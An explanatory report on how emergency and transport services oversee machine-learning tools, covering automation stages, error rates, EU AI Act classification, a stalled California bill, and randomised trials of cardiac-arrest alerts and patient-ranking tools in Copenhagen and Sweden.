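# Human oversight of machine-learning tools in emergency and transport operations: advice, pre-positioning, hospital routing and pilots

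## What the tools do, and where in an operation they act

Emergency services and transport operators use machine-learning tools in work where minutes matter. These tools are software that finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases. In an ambulance service, they may transcribe a caller's words, estimate the chance that a patient's heart has stopped, forecast where the next calls will come from or suggest a hospital. In a road or rail control room, they may forecast crashes and delays. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, describes AI in emergency communications centres as decision support, meaning that the output informs a person's decision but changes nothing until that person acts. Many of the tools work this way, though some already answer callers with no member of staff on the line. Human oversight covers how people check the tools' output, overrule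 it and keep the service running without it.

People in the field mostly say "AI", which covers many kinds of tool. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians across the United States and sorted the AI relevant to their work into four kinds: language models, which interpret and produce text; predictive models, which estimate risk from data such as vital signs or a heart tracing; computer vision; and speech processing. They use "automation" only for machines that follow a fixed procedure with no learned part, such as a device that does chest compressions, and they acknowledge that some products mix the two. The difference matters for oversight because an engineer can usually list in advance how a fixed procedure will fail, whereas a learned model can be wrong about a case that looks ordinary.

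### One call, from the ring to the hospital door

*Governing AI in emergency communications*, by Ramos, a police chief, describes how police calls to 911, the US emergency number, are usually handled. A person answers, types the details into a computer system, decides the priority and sends a unit. Ramos thinks this core model has hardly changed since the 1980s. Ambulance work also involves treating the patient and choosing a hospital.

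When a call is answered, a tool can transcribe or translate speech, and it can predict whether the call is an emergency. FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley* reports that the centre there receives about 1.1 million calls a year, of which 600,000 are non-emergency calls about matters such as noisy parties and stolen identities. The centre was about to put a chatbot on its non-emergency line, and 24 of Utah's 28 centres already used the technology. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, credits AI tools with cutting non-emergency call volume by up to 40% at one centre, Jeffcom 911, and by 36% on average at another, in Monterey County. Lower volume eases call-takers' workload, but these figures don't show how many of the diverted callers had an emergency.

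The next step is to set the call's priority. The call-taker may have to work out from a frightened husband's account whether his wife has fainted or is dying. A model could estimate the probability of cardiac arrest from the words and sounds of the call, then raise an alert or propose a priority level (a use that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk). But Pettet, Baxter and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response*, report from their conversations with emergency agencies that severity is very difficult to judge from a call for service.

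For that reason, Pettet and colleagues explain, the next step is dispatch (assigning a unit to an incident), and the agencies send the nearest free unit in case the incident turns out to be severe. Legal constraints leave them little room to do otherwise. A tool can still help by predicting how long each ambulance would take through the traffic, or which busy one will soon be free. But much of the decision about the woman in the kitchen was made earlier, perhaps an hour before her husband rang. If the agency had used a demand forecast to move a crew to the far side of town, the nearest ambulance is now further away. This is called pre-positioning, or "resource allocation" among engineers, and Pettet and colleagues likewise note that an allocation policy creates an implicit dispatch policy.

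As the crew drives to the scene, Hou and colleagues describe, paramedics build up a picture of it from the radio and a terminal in the vehicle. On arrival, they must check that picture against the hazards, bystanders and patient they find. Coordination demands are highest during treatment on scene. At that stage, a model could analyse the heart tracing or predict from the trend in vital signs that the patient is about to get worse.

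Finally, somebody has to choose where she goes. The closest emergency department may lack the specialist team she needs, and the hospital that has one may be twenty minutes farther away. A tool for hospital routing, which means choosing the hospital and the way there, would have to jointly predict what is wrong with her, how long each drive will take and which hospital can treat her when she arrives. It would base those predictions on the information passed on from earlier steps. If the call-taker recorded a faint and the crew has found nothing to contradict it, the tool would use that as the starting point for its predictions.

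### The same thing in a control room

Staff in a traffic control room also have to learn of an incident, judge it and respond by changing signs, closing a lane or sending help. It helps them to know where crashes are likely in the next few hours and whether one has already happened that nobody has phoned in. Predicting crashes is hard because they are rare at any given place and time. When Pettet and colleagues divided Tennessee's interstate highways into segments and the day into four-hour windows, more than 99% of the combinations of segment and window had no crash. To detect unreported crashes, the same group trained a neural network on traffic data, weather data and reports from Waze, an app on which drivers post what they see. On past records from Nashville, their system detected more than 40% of incidents earlier than the traditional channels had. Because the test used old data, it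 doesn't show what operators would have done with the early warnings.

In rail, a model might forecast how a late train will delay the ones behind it, recommend which of two trains should go first through a junction, or predict when a set of points will fail. Many railways already have software that sets routes, so a recommendation about which train goes first can lead to a green signal without any human action.

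### Four stages at which a machine can take over

A list of steps shows where in the operation a tool acts, but not how much of the step it takes over. The standard account of that is still a 2000 paper on human factors engineering, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. They divided any task into four stages that a designer can automate separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

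Speech recognition on a 911 line belongs to the first stage. It produces a transcript, which the call-taker interprets. If it transcribes a house number incorrectly, it can cause serious harm, but the caller is still on the line and the call-taker can ask again.

Analysis means drawing an inference that is not in the raw data, such as the probability of cardiac arrest in the example above. Tools that analyse calls are already in use, sometimes without the public being told. According to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026), Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years. The person still decides what to do at this stage, but a number or an alert from the tool, or the lack of one, can lead her to discount other evidence. This tendency is called automation bias.

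At the third stage, the software picks the action. A dispatch recommender that displays "send unit 12" is at this stage, even if the dispatcher has to click before the unit leaves.

The Utah chatbot reaches the fourth. It gathers details from callers, works out what they want, and either sends them the information or connects them to a person. During testing, it transfers callers to 911 automatically if the situation becomes an emergency. Nobody at the centre approves the transfer or, more importantly, a decision not to transfer.

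Parasuraman and his co-authors also held that each stage can be automated to a different degree. They gave a ten-point scale for choosing an action. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and one level higher it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. At the highest level, it decides everything and ignores the human. A dispatch centre can therefore be heavily automated in gathering information and barely automated in acting on it, so no single level describes the whole centre.

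Intrado (2026), which sells 911 technology, holds that a person must expressly approve every real-world decision that an AI system proposes, from sending a unit to closing an incident. This is a clear rule for dispatch, but it does not fit well as a description of centres that now run a chatbot able to deal with a caller from start to finish. Telling someone where to get fingerprinted is a minor decision, but the software first had to classify the call as one that needed nothing more.

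### Counting the errors

A tool that raises alerts can give a false alarm when there is no emergency, or miss a real emergency by raising no alert. Two ratios summarise how often these errors happen. Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the tool flags, and positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that turn out to be real.

When the emergency is rare the two can lie very far apart. Take 10,000 calls, of which 100 concern a cardiac arrest, and a tool that flags 90% of the arrests and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. (The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

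| | Cardiac arrest | Something else | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| All calls | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Positive predictive value is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. A call-taker using this tool gets more than five false alarms for each real one, even though the tool wrongly flags only one ordinary call in twenty, because ordinary calls are so much more common.

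The tool is right on 9,495 calls, or about 95%, but overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. A tool that never raised an alert would be right on 99% of calls and would miss every arrest.

An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before an alert, but the tool will then miss more cases. Suppose the stricter setting flags 70% of arrests and 1% of other calls. False alarms fall from 495 to 99 and positive predictive value rises to 41%, but missed arrests rise from 10 to 30. Pettet and colleagues describe the opposite extreme for road crashes, a system that raises an alert at every Waze report. It would catch most incidents but waste responders if a dispatcher sent one each time.

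Positive predictive value also depends on the mix of calls the tool receives. If one call in ten is a cardiac arrest, the first version, at its original setting, produces 900 true alerts and 450 false ones per 10,000 calls, so two alerts in three are now real. A positive predictive value measured in one service therefore may not hold in another with a different mix of calls.

Good scores on such measures may not lead to better results in the operation. When Pettet and colleagues fed several crash-forecasting models into a program that positions responders, the models with the best standard scores cut simulated response times by less than some lower-scoring models. The standard scores included the F1-score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The researchers concluded that developers have to test the whole chain, from forecast to response.

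The ten missed patients in the table matter most. If the call-taker, seeing no alert, also rates them too low, they are undertriaged, meaning that the service treats them as less urgent than they are. The ambulance then arrives later or with a less qualified crew. Overtriage, the reverse, ties up a crew that somebody else may need, but the crew usually discovers it on arrival, when the patient is less ill than expected. Undertriage leaves no alert to review, so a service may learn of it only when someone matches the call to a hospital record or a death certificate. A service can therefore receive complaints about a tool's false alarms for months while the tool's worst errors go uncounted.

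### How common the tools are

The most recent figure, reported in December 2026, is that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). It comes from the State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as call transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

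The 42% includes both centres that rely on a tool every night and centres still looking at products, so the share with a tool in live use is at most 42% and probably lower. The figure also counts centres, although the respondents were individuals.

Other surveys give quite different numbers, largely because they ask different people different questions. Intrado wrote in June 2026 that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI. In the same month, PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI* (2026) reported that 23% use it daily, based on a vendor's survey of 1,975 people that also covered police, prisons and fire services. The share can be far lower for any one function. EMS1 reported that only 4% of centres used automated screening of non-emergency calls, citing the 2025 Pulse of 9-1-1 survey of 1,379 respondents. NENA's *ICYMI* (2025) describes that survey as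 a joint project of NENA, a professional association, and the software company Carbyne. A single state can differ greatly from such an average, as Utah's 24 centres out of 28 show. Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest, and none measures how often a tool's output changes what happens to a patient.

Rules and training lag behind use. In the PowerDMS survey, half of the agencies had no AI policy, and 66% had given their staff no formal training. A single rule cannot cover transcripts, cardiac arrest alerts, forecasts used to position ambulances, and chatbots that decide who reaches a person. These tools act at different steps, take over different amounts of the work, and differ in how easy their failures are to see. A policy therefore needs to set out how much checking and backup each use requires.

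## How to tell advice, resource allocation and autonomous action apart

A service has to know how it is using a tool before it can decide how much checking and backup the tool needs. In an advisory use, the software makes a suggestion about a live case, and the operator can reject it and has what she needs to do so. Resource allocation, such as pre-positioning ambulances, happens before anyone has called. In autonomous action, the system acts on its output without waiting for a person's approval.

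A person can approve both advice and resource allocation, so checking for human approval distinguishes them from autonomous action but not from each other. A call-taker who sees a cardiac arrest alert accepts or rejects it while the caller is still on the line. A duty officer who approves a proposal to pre-position a crew does so before anyone can know who will wait longer because of it.

Under the EU's AI Act, systems whose intended use makes them high-risk are subject to duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain dozens of examples, including several pairs of nearly identical tools that are classified differently. The legal classes do not match the three kinds of use above, but the examples are still useful here because the Commission had to give a reason for each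 one.

### When the EU rules apply

The European Commission published the draft guidelines for comment on 19 May 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026) still expects regulators to use the guidelines as a starting point, and reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission had apparently not done so by 12 November, when the legal publisher Legal 500 (2026) still called the text a draft in *AI In HR*.

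The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), that law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and set two new start dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency dispatch and road traffic control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had been published by that month.

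A system that enters service before the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, according to the European Commission, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A city ambulance service that installed a call-classification tool in 2026 and did not significantly change its design could therefore use it for about four years before the duties applied.

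### Purpose decides the class

The provider, usually the company that develops the tool, must classify it by its intended purpose before putting it on the market. The European Commission infers that purpose from everything the provider publishes, including instructions, contracts and sales material. Excluding emergency use in the terms of service will not help a provider whose advertising shows the tool in a dispatch room. If an agency buys a tool that is not classed as high-risk and changes its purpose to a high-risk use, the agency may take on the provider's duties.

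Two entries in Annex III matter most for emergency and transport operators. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls, dispatch first responders, set dispatch priorities, or triage emergency patients. Point 2 covers safety components used in running critical infrastructure, including road traffic and electricity supply. Rail and aviation are not on that list, but AI built into rail systems can still be high-risk under the rules for regulated products, as can a triage tool that qualifies as a medical device.

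The Commission's examples under point 5(d) do not include hospital routing. Choosing a hospital differs from evaluating a call, and it happens after a unit has been assigned. A tool that picks the hospital by predicting what is wrong with the patient would probably count as a triage system or a medical device, but a provider could argue otherwise. The omission is odd because a patient sent to the wrong hospital may not get a second chance.

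The European Commission is firm that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of systems already classed as high-risk. A dispatch recommender that waits for a person's approval before any unit leaves is therefore as high-risk as one that sends the unit itself. The rule makes sense, because adding an approval button would otherwise free the provider from the duties meant to ensure that the person pressing it can spot a mistake.

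### The exemptions, and what "preparatory" means

Article 6(3) of the Act does let some Annex III systems out. The provider may exempt a system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from past patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
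- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment that somebody else will make.

The provider makes this judgement itself. The European Commission wants providers to read the four conditions narrowly, because they exempt systems on the grounds that such systems do not materially influence the outcome. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

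Most of the argument in emergency work will be about the word "preparatory". The European Commission looks at the task's role in the decision and how close it comes to the final human choice. General input can be preparatory, but a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case cannot, because it plays a decisive part in what follows. For example, when a dispatcher takes a call about chest pain, software that brings up the service's written rules on chest pain gives her general information. Software that displays "probable cardiac arrest, top priority" has evaluated the patient, and it stays in the high-risk class even if she ignores the evaluation.

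The exemptions do not cover systems that profile people, which are always high-risk if their purpose falls within Annex III. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, and the Commission's examples include health, location and movements. A model that estimates from a caller's words whether a patient's heart has stopped would probably meet that definition, but a forecast of rainfall or of the number of calls per district would not. The exemptions are therefore much more useful for tools that predict conditions in an area than for tools that assess a patient.

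### A transcript or an alert

The European Commission places one call-transcription tool outside point 5(d) because it helps the call-taker evaluate the call but doesn't evaluate or classify the call itself. The tool transcribes calls that are of poor quality or from people in panic, and picks out relevant keywords, so the call-taker doesn't have to ask the caller to repeat things.

A second tool also transcribes calls in real time. It compares each call with data from earlier calls and checks for signs of a life-threatening emergency, to help the call-taker judge severity. The Commission classifies this tool as high-risk, although it describes it as an assistant that enhances human decision-making. It also classifies as high-risk software that monitors callers waiting in a queue and alerts staff if one of them seems to be in mortal danger, even if a person still decides priority.

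Both transcription tools spot keywords, so the distinction between them is slight. If the simpler tool prints "not breathing" in red, the developer may see this as formatting, but a busy call-taker will soon learn to look for red, and then to relax when there isn't any. By then she is using the display as a classifier. Asking what the absence of a mark means makes the distinction easier to apply. It means nothing in a plain transcript, because every word is there to read, but once the software marks some calls as dangerous, an unmarked call looks safer than it may be.

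The same reasoning explains an exemption for tools used at the scene of an incident. The Commission describes a display that combines data from responders, drones and sensors to show an on-site commander where casualties are and details such as their body temperature. The display is close enough to triage to fall within point 5(d), but the provider may exempt it because it arranges existing facts without ranking the casualties. The exemption would no longer apply if a later version sorted them by urgency.

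Chatbots are harder to classify. A European centre might put one on its non-emergency line, as the centre in the Salt Lake Valley was about to do. The Commission takes its idea of an emergency call from EU telecommunications law, where the caller contacts an emergency centre to get emergency relief. The chatbot would have to distinguish calls that fit this description, such as one from someone with chest pain who has rung the wrong number, from calls that don't, such as a complaint about a noisy party. The Commission classes a mental health chatbot that judges how urgently people need help as high-risk, partly because it might misclassify them. By analogy, the non-emergency chatbot would be high-risk too, even if most of its calls are routine.

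### Whether the wildfire line can hold

The most useful examples for pre-positioning concern wildfires. The European Commission says point 5(d) does not cover a system that models how a fire might spread given wind, temperature and vegetation, because the system has no link to dispatch.

A system that interprets wildfire risk before a probable emergency, to help set priorities for pre-positioned firefighters, falls within point 5(d). Its provider may still exempt it as preparatory, because human analysts and the competent commander will evaluate and confirm the priorities. But if the system also clearly recommends how to allocate staff, or triggers dispatch on its own, it is high-risk.

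The difference between the exempt tool and the high-risk one has to lie in their output, which is information about risk for the exempt tool and an allocation of people for the high-risk one. The commander's confirmation cannot be the difference, because the Commission says that the high-risk tool also supports staff and does not replace their decision.

An inspector could tell whether a tool shows a forecast or an allocation by looking at the screen, which is a real advantage in a legal rule. But the difference may matter little to the people in the fire's path. Suppose a commander has six spare engines to place in three districts, and the tool forecasts three fires in the north, two in the valley and one on the coast. If she normally places engines in proportion to expected fires, the forecast gives her the allocation. A product that printed the same three numbers under the heading "engines"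 would be high-risk, while one that printed them under "expected fires" might be exempt. If the forecast for the coast is too low, the coast will have too few engines with either product.

A more basic problem with the exemption is that an exempt system must not affect the substance of the decision, but a fire service buys risk information to put engines in better places. Any useful tool will change those placements and so affect the substance of the decision.

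The Commission could reply that an ordinary weather forecast also changes where commanders put engines, and nobody thinks the forecaster has allocated them. The commander still has to weigh the risk against things the forecast leaves out, such as tired crews, a closed road or a nursing home that would take hours to evacuate. This reply is good as long as she does weigh them, but it is much weaker on a day with a dozen warnings, when copying the ranking is the fastest way to decide.

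Users can also easily cross the line after buying the tool. The European Commission has partly anticipated this by treating several AI systems as one when their joint output materially influences an individual decision, so a provider can't escape the high-risk class by selling the forecast and the allocator as separate modules. But an officer could type the forecast into a spreadsheet that divides engines by a fixed formula, and the spreadsheet might well fall outside the Act's definition of AI. The forecast could then keep its exemption even though the forecast and spreadsheet together do what the high-risk tool does.

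The wildfire line probably works as a rule about what providers may display, but it is a poor guide to how much an error would matter. The Commission cites no record of how commanders use such tools. A fire service could create its own by logging, for a season, the placement the forecast alone would imply and the placement the commander chose. If the two almost always match, the service should give the forecast the checks that an allocation tool needs, whatever its legal class.

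### Traffic lights, and the weight of a backup

Under point 2 of Annex III, the test is instead whether the system is a safety component. The European Commission reads this term to mean a component that itself directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that could injure people or damage property. Software that only informs, organises or optimises does not qualify. A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly is a safety component, but a platform that analyses traffic data and offers insights on flow is not, because it triggers no change in how the traffic is managed.

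This pair comes closest to the everyday distinction between informing and acting, but the Commission does not always apply that distinction. Its high-risk list for roads also includes a real-time translation tool for conversations between a control centre and drivers. The tool controls nothing, but the Commission lists it because safety may depend on both sides understanding each other.

A backup can take a system out of point 2. The Commission says that deciding whether something is a safety component should include considering whether a redundant or backup system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. This helps to explain why the Commission counts detecting worn parts as a safety function when neglecting them could directly lead to injury, yet leaves a predictive maintenance tool for roads outside the class. It reasons that the tool is one precaution among several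 and that the roads can operate safely without it. A similar tool for gas pipelines is outside because the existing safety systems keep working independently.

Similar reasoning applies to software that warns an electricity control centre of an impending outage. The software is one precaution among several, and an operator decides whether to act on its warnings. The Commission correctly adds that a false warning does not cause an outage, but automation bias may also lead operators to assume that no warning means no outage is coming, and to neglect their other checks. The software would then no longer be one precaution among several, even though its code had not changed.

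The Commission gives backups no such role under point 5(d). An ambulance centre's call-classification software is still high-risk even if the centre has trained every call-taker to carry on with paper cards. There is good reason to treat the two differently, because paper cards help when everyone can see that the software has crashed, but not when working software rates a patient too low.

Point 2 also makes a system high-risk only if the operator's member state has formally identified that operator as critical. The same traffic-light controller could therefore be high-risk in one city and not in another, even though the junctions are equally dangerous. A traffic authority will learn little from the legal class alone about how much checking its controller needs.

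### California's attempt to require human oversight

Senator Jerry McNerney's California bill, SB 833, took critical infrastructure as its starting point. It concerned state agencies that use AI or other automated decision systems to operate, manage, oversee or control access to such infrastructure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) describes critical infrastructure as systems or assets so vital that their incapacity, unintended use or destruction would do grave damage.

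Summaries of the bill differ on how strict the oversight would have been. LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session* mentions both real-time monitoring and human approval of plans or actions the AI proposes. AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025), a machine-generated summary that no editor had reviewed, lists real-time monitoring, annual assessments and safety training, but no approval of individual actions. For emergency services, the most important limit was that the duties fell on state agencies. As the committees described it, the bill would not have covered dispatch centres run by cities or counties, or private ambulance companies.

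The EU and California approaches differ most for tools that only inform. A traffic analytics platform is outside the EU's high-risk class because it triggers no action. In California, a state road agency that used the same platform to help manage a critical highway might have had to appoint people to oversee it. The California approach would have spared agencies from arguing about what counts as preparatory. It is weaker for fast systems, because a person monitoring a controller that changes hundreds of signals an hour cannot give real thought to each change before it happens.

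The bill passed the Senate 37–0 in June 2025 and an Assembly committee 15–0 the next month, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). On 13 August 2026, the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it "under submission", according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), so it did not go to a vote of the full Assembly. A bill held at that point in the second year of a two-year session normally dies with the session.

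### Four sorting questions

Operators need a test they can apply to a specific use of a tool on a specific occasion, including uses that no law covers. The four questions below combine the distinctions above and have no legal force.

1. Does the output name a case, a unit or a place? "Heavy rain tonight" leaves the staff nearly everything to work out. "Send boat 3 to Mill Lane" leaves them only a yes or no.
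2. Does it take effect without approval? This includes doing nothing, as when a chatbot fails to transfer a caller.
3. Can an error be undone in time, meaning before it hurts someone? The answer may differ between a false alarm and a miss.
4. Does anything independent stand behind it? What counts is something that would prevent the harm when the output is wrong, as well as when the software is down.

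Suppose a model forecasts in the early afternoon that a river will flood the streets around Mill Lane at about nine that evening. A county could use that forecast in four ways.

| Use of the forecast | Names a case, unit or place? | Takes effect without approval? | Can an error be undone in time? | Anything independent behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map on the control-room wall | A district | No | Usually, as staff have hours to check | River gauges, other forecasts, residents' calls |
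| Proposal to move two boat crews to a riverside station | Crews and a station | No | Only if the crews can get back before someone else needs them | Any crews left elsewhere |
| Suggestion of which boat to send to a caller | A caller and a boat | No | For a few minutes, while the boat is on its way | What the caller tells the dispatcher |
| Barrier that closes an underpass | An underpass | Yes | A needless closure can; a missed one may not | A separate water sensor, if there is one |

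The flood map is the weakest form of decision support. It identifies a district, but no one acts until an officer has decided what a flood there would mean for roads, homes and crews. The European Commission excludes tools that identify flood-prone regions from point 5(d) as long as they have no link to dispatch.

Moving the boats is resource allocation. If the water rises on the other side of the county, where the crews used to be, they may need forty minutes to get back, and no one there will know that a forecast contributed to the delay. A quick review may miss this risk and treat the move as being as safe as the map, because an officer approves it. In the EU, this use would be high-risk if the tool recommended which crews to move, and possibly exempt if it only informed the officer about flood risk.

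When a family calls from a flooded house and the software suggests boat 3, the software is advisory if the dispatcher can see where the other boats are and has time to choose one of them. If eleven calls are waiting and the screen shows only boat 3, she cannot meaningfully reject the suggestion. Her approval then adds very little safety, and the county should plan for errors as though the software were sending the boats. The system would be high-risk under point 5(d) in either case.

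The underpass barrier acts autonomously. The nearest European example is a system that links live water levels to the management of locks for road traffic, which is high-risk if a critical operator uses it. If the barrier closes unnecessarily, the main consequence is a detour, though that could delay an ambulance. If it stays open during a flood, a driver may be in deep water before anyone in the control room notices. A float switch wired directly to the barrier would close it at a set depth, regardless of the forecast. If the forecasting model also takes its readings from that switch, a float stuck in the mud can make both fail.

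## Advisory tools in ambulance dispatch centres

Researchers have tested two kinds of advisory tool for ambulance dispatch in trials that randomly assigned which cases got the tool's help. One raises an alert during a call if the patient's heart may have stopped. The other compares patients already waiting for an ambulance and marks the one at highest risk. Staff in both trials could reject the suggestion, so the results show how much of a tool's accuracy carries over into their decisions.

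### An alert while the caller is on the line

When someone's heart stops, a bystander can keep blood moving with chest compressions, but often only if the call-taker recognises the cardiac arrest and explains what to do. Survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without compressions, according to *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on whether medical AI should explain its output.

Copenhagen's ambulance service tested a tool meant to help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest sooner. A neural network converts the sound of the call into text, and a second program, a classifier, uses the text to estimate the probability of cardiac arrest. It updates the estimate every second using everything said so far, so a remark such as "he's gone blue" might raise the probability. When the probability passes a preset threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The tool gives no reasons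 for the alert, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. The dispatcher can ignore the alert, but if she accepts it, she has to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

On recorded calls, the tool had identified cardiac arrests in a median of 44 seconds, against 54 seconds for dispatchers (Blomberg, 2019). Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested it on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019 (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). Whenever the tool detected a possible arrest, they randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert. They then used the national cardiac arrest register to confirm which calls had been arrests, and compared the 654 that met their other criteria. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they could see the alert and 90.5%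 when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and took about 1.7 minutes to do so in both groups.

The tool found more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did. The comparison below covers all 169,049 calls it processed, of which 1,110 involved cardiac arrests.

| Measure | Tool | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls wrongly taken for arrests | 2.6% | 0.4% |
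| Suspected arrests that were real (positive predictive value) | 17.8% | 55.8% |

This higher sensitivity made little difference to what dispatchers did. They recognised the arrest on average 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when the software hid it. Dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests while the alert was on display.

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and write that they should have trained the dispatchers more. But the dispatchers had some reason for caution. More than four in five alerts were false, and the alerts gave no reasons to help dispatchers tell the true ones from the false ones. Still, obeying every alert would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%, because about two-thirds of the false alarms concerned patients who got the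 full cardiac arrest response anyway.

The trial's design may also have hidden a small benefit. It included only arrests that the tool had flagged, and dispatchers recognised most of those without help. Even if they had acted on every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10. A gain of two or three points would matter over thousands of arrests, but this trial was too small to confirm one.

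Later studies have supported the accuracy figures but have not settled whether alerts help. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review of research up to August 2026, report that a Swedish tool recognised 86% of arrests, at a median of 72 seconds compared with 94 for dispatchers. They also summarise *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), which found that the arrests missed by the Copenhagen tool often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or language barriers. Other researchers have studied different conditions. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, evaluated a model for recognising strokes, but their study was retrospective and exploratory.

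### Ranking the patients who are waiting

A more recent trial, MADLAD, covered situations in which one ambulance became free and at least two patients needed it. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*) ran it at a dispatch centre in Uppsala, Sweden, from February 2021 to December 2024, and at a second centre in Västmanland for the last six months of that period.

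At these centres, nurses answer the calls and a separate dispatcher assigns the ambulances. The nurse works through questions from an older, rule-based system, adds notes and chooses a priority level. The tool turns the nurse's record into 2,367 variables. Of these, 1,432 represent words or pairs of words in the notes, and 861 represent specific answers to the questions. The rest cover the type of call and details such as the patient's age and location.

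From these variables, the tool makes four separate estimates. They are the chances that:

- the crew will find something abnormal in the patient's airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness;
- the ambulance will drive to hospital with lights and sirens;
- the crew will have to do something for the patient, such as giving medication or alerting the hospital;
- the hospital will admit the patient within 72 hours, or the patient will die within 30 days.

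The tool uses gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It then combines the four estimates into one risk score, using weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1. In a simplified example with invented figures, a man with a fever has estimated chances of 45%, 15%, 40% and 30%, so his score is 4 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 2.8. A woman with abdominal pain has chances of 30%, 10%, 60% and 50%, so her score is 2.5. The man ranks higher, although the woman is more likely to be admitted or die. The weights reflect a judgement about what makes an ambulance urgent, which a dispatcher cannot see from the ranking alone.

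When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher ticked the waiting patients on her screen and pressed a button to score them. A random draw decided whether the software showed her the result or only stored the scores. If it showed the result, the patient with the highest score was marked in red when the tool's confidence was high and in orange when it was low, and she could click for more information. In both cases, before the ambulance left, she discussed the patients with the nurses who had assessed them, which makes this a strong form of advisory use.

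The trial covered only adults whom a nurse had rated low priority, meaning they needed an ambulance but not lights and sirens. This limited the harm a bad suggestion could do, because the nurse had already judged these patients to be at relatively low risk and none of them would be referred elsewhere without an ambulance. Most shortages also occur in this group, because the centres usually keep an ambulance free for the most urgent calls. Dispatchers left out situations in which something other than the patients' condition should decide between them, such as the distance to each patient or one of them lying outdoors in the cold.

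### What happened when dispatchers saw the ranking

The analysis covered 1,245 situations involving 2,764 patients. The free ambulance went to the patient who turned out to be sickest in 68.3% of situations with the tool and 62.5% without it, or about one more correct choice in every 17 situations. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, partly because ties counted as correct.

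Dispatchers made about 2.2 correct choices for each incorrect one with the tool and about 1.7 without it. Spangler and colleagues put the ratio of these odds (the odds ratio) at 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00, which would mean no effect, to 1.63. The p-value of 0.047 is just below the conventional limit of 0.05. The researchers acknowledge that the result can fall on either side of that limit depending on the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs.

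The researchers had planned to collect 1,500 situations but stopped early so that one of them could include the study in a doctoral thesis. A favourable result is unlikely to have prompted the stop, because they had written the main analysis before extracting the outcome data, but the smaller sample left the estimate less certain. More seriously, some dispatchers may have tried again when they were assigned to work without the tool. The researchers excluded 350 draws, nearly all because the dispatcher had entered the same patients again before sending any of them an ambulance, and 200 of those had originally been assigned to the group without the tool. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias, although patients' ages and sexes were similar in the two groups.

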